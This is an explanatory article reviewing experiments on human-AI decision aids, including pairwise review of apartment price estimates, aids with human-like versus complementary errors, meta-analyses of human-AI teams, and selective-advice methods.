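| Random pairs | 29 percent | $400 | –$7,800 |
| Chosen pairs | 39 percent | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| Chosen pairs, with the majority's view | 43 percent | $28,100 | $26,300 |

People revised 29 percent of their estimates when they took a second look without help, but neither this nor random pairs significantly improved accuracy or agreement. The three other forms of review improved both. The machine's price had by far the largest effect, while the effects of the chosen pairs were small by the usual standards (about 0.15 standard deviations).

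Part of the gap arises because people who reviewed chosen pairs didn't see every apartment. The share of revisions implies that they saw only about 17 of the 30, and they revised around 70 percent of the estimates they did see. Averaged over those 17 apartments, reviewing chosen pairs reduced error by roughly $58,000 per apartment, still well below $104,900. Reviewing pairs also took longer than reviewing apartments one by one.

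Telling people what the majority thought had no significant added effect. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggest that the information may have been redundant, because someone who sees two apartments side by side can often guess which one others would call more expensive. Choosing which pairs people reviewed helped even without this information, as participants who never heard the majority's view still revised 69 percent of the pairs toward it and only 7 percent away from it.

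### Agreement on a wrong price

Researchers need real prices to train a model that estimates prices, but they need only people's comparisons to train one that chooses pairs for review. Pairwise review could therefore help groups of teachers mark essays more consistently, or groups of reviewers assess research papers, even though nobody has a list of correct marks to train a program on. In the experiment, it also improved accuracy because the majority was usually right about which apartment was more expensive. The model trained on the majority's judgements put 88.5 percent of pairs in the correct order of price.

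Comparing pairs of apartments can correct the order of someone's price estimates but is less suited to correcting their level. Participants tended to underestimate prices, and a comparison between two apartments does not show that both estimates are too low. Consistent with this, chosen pairs and the machine's price each reduced the share of pairs that participants put in the wrong order by about 5 percentage points, but the machine's price reduced the error in dollars at least three times as much as chosen pairs did.

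The machine's price has a different weakness, which is that people often copy it, so their estimates agree whether or not it is right. Participants who saw the price moved 65 percent of their estimates closer to it and copied it exactly in almost half of those cases, so about 31 percent of all their final estimates were the machine's own number.

Suppose three people value an apartment at $800,000, $1 million and $1.2 million, and its real price is $1 million. A program estimates $1.4 million, and each person moves halfway towards that figure, to $1.1 million, $1.2 million and $1.3 million. The average distance from the group's mean has halved, from about $133,000 to $67,000, but the average error has risen from $133,000 to $200,000. The group's average, which was exactly right before the advice because the errors cancelled out, is now $200,000 too high.

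*(De)Noise* did not test such a case, because its model gave good advice. A pilot study with the ProPublica data came closer, with advice that was right only 58 percent of the time. The advice had no significant effect on agreement overall. It increased agreement about some defendants and reduced it about others, typically those whom most people had judged correctly before wrong advice changed some of their minds. Majority opinion can mislead people in the same way, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that methods like theirs could silence minorities whose different judgements reflect different knowledge or experience.

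## Do people listen more to a machine that makes the same mistakes as they do?

A decision aid can correct a person's mistakes only if it is right about some of the cases the person gets wrong. Suppose a person and a program each answer yes or no in 50 cases, and each get 30 right. If they are wrong about the same 20 cases, they never disagree, and the person gets 30 right with or without the advice.

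Now suppose that the program's 20 errors all fall among the 30 cases that the person gets right. The program is then right in all 20 cases that the person gets wrong. Someone who took only the good advice would get all 50 cases right, while someone who took only the bad advice would get 10 right, or 20 percent. Following all the advice, or ignoring all of it, would still give 30 right answers.

The main argument for complementary decision aids, which make mistakes on different cases from most people, is that a person and such an aid could be more accurate together than a person and an aid that makes the same mistakes. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that in much of the research favouring complementary aids, the program selects which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. People who use a decision aid have to work out for themselves which advice to take.

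People may distrust a program whose errors look absurd to them. In 2021 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed a "modern Turing test", under which a system may make mistakes that a person might make, but not ones that people would find absurd. Some experiments have also found algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over a machine's. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that when people saw a human and an algorithm make the same mistake, they lost confidence in the algorithm faster. Other experiments, however, have found people more receptive to machines than to human advisers. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suspected that the kind of mistake might matter as well as who makes it.

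### Eighteen aids with chosen errors

The researchers first had to learn where people make mistakes so that they could build aids that make the same ones. They asked 305 Americans to judge 50 cases each, without help, in one of three tasks: predicting whether Broward County defendants would commit a new crime, judging whether people in photographs were over 21, or predicting whether speed daters wanted to see their dates again. On average, participants were right in 59 percent of the recidivism and dating cases and 72 percent of the age cases.

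The researchers then made decision aids by reversing some of the true answers. A human-like aid gave wrong answers in the cases most people had got wrong, a complementary one in the cases most people had got right, and a third in random cases. Each came in two versions, one as accurate as a majority vote of the participants (60 percent for recidivism, 64 for dating and 76 for age) and the other right 84 percent of the time. With three tasks, this made 18 aids.

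Two defendants illustrate the difference. The first, a 27-year-old man charged with misdemeanour domestic violence, had three earlier convictions, and 89 percent of people expected him to reoffend. The second, a 34-year-old woman charged with possessing cocaine, had twelve, and 94 percent expected her to reoffend. Only the woman reoffended. The human-like aid predicted that both would reoffend, and the complementary aid predicted that neither would. Each aid was wrong once, but the complementary aid would have looked wrong to most people both times.

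In the main experiment, 596 other people each worked with one program on 50 cases, answering before and after they saw its advice. The first 25 cases were practice, and participants learned after each one whether they and the program had been right. In the other 25, they got no feedback but gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They rated the program after each half.

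Participants rated the human-like aids as more useful, more accurate and more predictable than the complementary ones, although both kinds were equally accurate. On five-point scales, the gap was 0.4 points for usefulness and 0.6 for predictability. Participants estimated, on average, that the human-like aids were 74 percent accurate and the complementary aids 68 percent. If the groups were of similar size, the true average was about 75 percent, so participants underrated the complementary aids and judged the human-like ones about correctly.

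### More persuasive, but with less to say

The main results are in the table below. The last two columns come from a regression that separates right advice from wrong.

| Aid | First answers that disagreed with the aid | Opposing advice taken | Overall influence | Good opposing advice taken | Bad opposing advice taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 26 percent | 43 percent | 9.9 points | 47 percent | 34 percent |
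| Random errors | 44 percent | 31 percent | 12.8 points | 37 percent | 21 percent |
| Complementary | 57 percent | 26 percent | 14.4 points | 36 percent | 12 percent |

When an aid disagreed with them, participants took its advice 43 percent of the time if it was human-like and 26 percent of the time if it was complementary. (The paper's text misprints these figures as 0.43% and 0.26%.) But the complementary aids contradicted participants more than twice as often, and so changed more answers in total. Both differences are highly significant and remained when Grgić-Hlača and colleagues controlled for the task, the aid's accuracy and the half of the experiment.

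The aid's accuracy mattered about as much as the pattern of its errors. Participants were 18 points more likely to take opposing advice from versions that were 84 percent accurate than from the less accurate ones. They were also 7 points more likely to take it in the second half, but the money, the lack of feedback, practice and tiredness could all have contributed to the increase.

### Who disagrees with which aid

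People may trust a program more when they can understand its mistakes, which is the natural reading, but the result could also arise because the two aids contradicted different people. When the complementary aid predicted that the 27-year-old man would not reoffend, it contradicted the roughly 89 percent who expected a new crime, while the human-like aid contradicted only the other 11 percent. People who give an unusual answer may be less sure of it, and so easier to persuade, whatever they think of the program.

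This problem remains even when good advice is separated from bad. Good advice from a human-like aid often goes to the few people who got an easy case wrong, while good advice from a complementary aid often goes to the many who got a hard case wrong. Bad advice from a human-like aid goes to the minority who got a hard case right. Bad advice from a complementary aid contradicts people on easy cases, where they are right and probably know it, which may be why they followed so little of it.

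The paper's statistical models account for some participants changing their minds more than others and some cases producing more changes than others, but not for the difference between people who gave the common answer to a case and people who gave the rare one. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because it makes the groups alike overall but not the people within each group who disagree with the aid.

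The ratings give some reason to doubt that trust explains the whole result. Participants rated the human-like aids and those with random errors about equally accurate and useful, yet they took opposing advice from the human-like aids 12 points more often. They rated the complementary aids well below the random ones, but the difference in how often they took opposing advice from the two was not statistically significant. Trust could still play a part through predictability, the only rating on which the human-like aids clearly beat the random ones.

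The existing data could provide a better test. Averaged over the three tasks and two accuracy levels, the human-like and complementary aids gave the same correct advice in about half of the cases, because one made its errors on the hardest cases and the other on the easiest. A participant who got one of these shared cases wrong received the same opposing advice from either aid. If people still followed the human-like aid more often, the likely reason would be its record in the other cases. The paper does not report this comparison.

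### Small gains in accuracy

Complementary aids also raised accuracy slightly more than human-like ones did. This analysis was exploratory, with no prediction made beforehand, and the difference was only just significant (p < .05). The published averages imply that accuracy rose from about 63 percent by roughly 9 points with complementary aids and 6 with human-like ones.

Participants took more advice from human-like aids, both good and bad, and similarity did not help them tell the two apart. The gap between the shares of good and bad advice they took was wider with complementary aids (23 points) than with human-like ones (13 points). That does not prove they judged the advice better, since the bad advice mostly concerned easy cases.

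Grgić-Hlača and colleagues nevertheless find one advantage for human-like aids in accuracy. Among the cases where the participant's first answer or the advice was right, the final answer was right significantly more often with human-like aids (p < .001).

The measure gives higher scores for human-like aids even when people ignore their advice. In the example of 50 cases, a person who ignores all advice gets 30 right. If the program makes the same errors as the person, 30 is also the most they could have got right, so they score 100 percent. If the program is right wherever the person is wrong, the most is 50, so the same answers score 60 percent.

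The published averages suggest that this accounts for the whole gap. If participants had ignored all the advice, they would have achieved about 77 percent of the potential with human-like aids and 65 percent with complementary ones. After the advice, they achieved about 84 and 74 percent. A fairer measure divides the net gain in accuracy by the share of answers that the aid could have corrected. The result is about 31 percent for human-like aids and 26 percent for complementary ones, a smaller difference that nobody has tested.

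A real program would probably gain less from being complementary. The researchers built their aids from the true outcomes, so the complementary aid was right about the 27-year-old man, whom most people misjudged from his record. A program trained on the same few facts would often make the same mistake. The versions that were right 84 percent of the time were also far more accurate than COMPAS or the model in the 2019 experiment, which were both correct about two thirds of the time. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues note that real aids' errors may differ less from human errors.

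### People, programs and the better of the two

By the same estimates, participants' final answers were about 72 percent accurate with the complementary aids and 69 percent with the human-like ones. They did better than they would have alone, but worse than the aids, which averaged 75 percent.

This is a common result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, as in Gummadi's recidivism experiments. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small gain that was not statistically significant on its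 own.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better to begin with. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, and where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |
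| Identifying birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |

Both tasks left room for improvement. If the errors of people and AI were independent, at least one would be right on 88 percent of the reviews and 95 percent of the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people who are already good at a task benefit most from an AI that makes different mistakes than they do.

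Psychologists have other explanations for why people worsen the results of a program that is better than they are. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, people responsible for a decision want to contribute something, and they tend to underestimate the program's accuracy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and found a similar overall pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is a comparison between studies, so dividing the work may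 not have caused the improvement.

### Showing advice only when it helps

If people cannot reliably pick out the good advice, a program could try to do it for them. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained a program on earlier participants' predictions about defendants to recognise when advice was likely to improve an estimate. They then asked 1,096 online workers to estimate risks for 50 defendants each. All estimated first without help. Some then saw advice in every case, some only in cases the program chose, and some in random cases.

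Green and Chen used a scale where 1 is perfect. Workers scored 0.719 with no advice, 0.770 when they saw advice every time and 0.781 when they saw it only in chosen cases. The risk model alone scored about 0.80. Workers accepted 74 percent of the advice when they saw it only in chosen cases, compared with 31 percent when they saw it every time.

Most of that increase occurred even when the cases were chosen at random. Workers who saw advice in random cases accepted 68 percent of it but scored only 0.755, lower than workers who always saw advice. A program can therefore become much more persuasive without making its users more accurate, which is also a reason to be cautious about the persuasiveness of human-like aids.

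*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) also varied the form of the help. Participants chose exercises for fictitious people. For each choice, a program decided whether to give them a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a recommendation on request, or nothing. It had learned from 142 earlier participants which option led to the most right answers. It mostly gave recommendations when the AI was right and withheld them when the AI was wrong, so the method relies on a good signal of when the AI is likely to be wrong.

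In experiments with 316 and 964 people, this selective help led to more accurate decisions than giving a recommendation and explanation every time. Harvard's engineering school announced the journal version in 2026 and said that people given this help beat both the AI and unaided people "in many cases". But in the first experiment only people who enjoy demanding thinking significantly beat the AI (75 against 71 percent), and in the second only people who enjoy it less did (77 against 73 percent).

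Another proposal builds directly on the 2022 study. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, combine one model that agrees with people where they are confident with another that corrects them where they are unsure. They assume that people never change a confident answer, and that when unsure they follow the program with this probability:

probability of following = 1 − share of confident answers that the program contradicts

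If a program contradicts 30 percent of someone's confident answers, that person follows it in 70 percent of the cases where they are unsure. In a simulation with photographs of dogs and everyday objects, people were right 65 percent of the time alone, 70 percent with a purely complementary model and 75 percent with the combination.

Amin and colleagues used real data on people's accuracy and confidence but simulated their responses to advice, so the result depends on the assumption about trust. The 2022 study only partially supports that assumption, because the people who disagreed with each aid may have differed in confidence. Kovach and colleagues' participants even changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a confident answer, though someone whose estimate drops from 95 to 60 percent still gives the same yes-or-no answer.

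A program can also leave part of the choice to the person in every case. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires, and a program limited the moves they could choose from. They did about 30 percent better than people playing without it, and over 2 percent better than the AI agent the program was based on.

### What college advisers know

In all three tasks of the 2022 study, participants saw only a short profile or a photograph. Professionals often have information that a program lacks, which gives them another way to complement it. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, looked for evidence of this in a randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advisers used a program that flagged students at risk of failing. One adviser learned that a student could not walk far and planned a timetable with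 classrooms close together.

The researchers paired students who had nearly identical university records. If advisers were responding only to those records, then which student in a pair received a certain kind of help should not predict who later did better, unless the help itself made a difference. For 5 of the 20 kinds of help, who received it did predict later grades or enrolment. These five made up 67 percent of the advisers' interventions, so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two thirds of them may have drawn on expertise the program lacked.

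That figure is closer to an upper limit for these five kinds of help than to a measurement, because it counts every use of them. The test also cannot separate good targeting from other explanations. For instance, students who already plan to return next term may be more likely to ask for a timetable. Three of the five kinds of help were associated with lower grades, which could mean that advisers spotted students in trouble or that the help did harm. The advisers' notes support the first explanation, since they often include money problems, family circumstances and other details missing from the records.

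After four years, students in the trial's advising programme had grades 0.16 points higher on average than those with ordinary advisers. But the trial compared two whole systems of advising, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' knowledge. Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the trial to find significant benefits.
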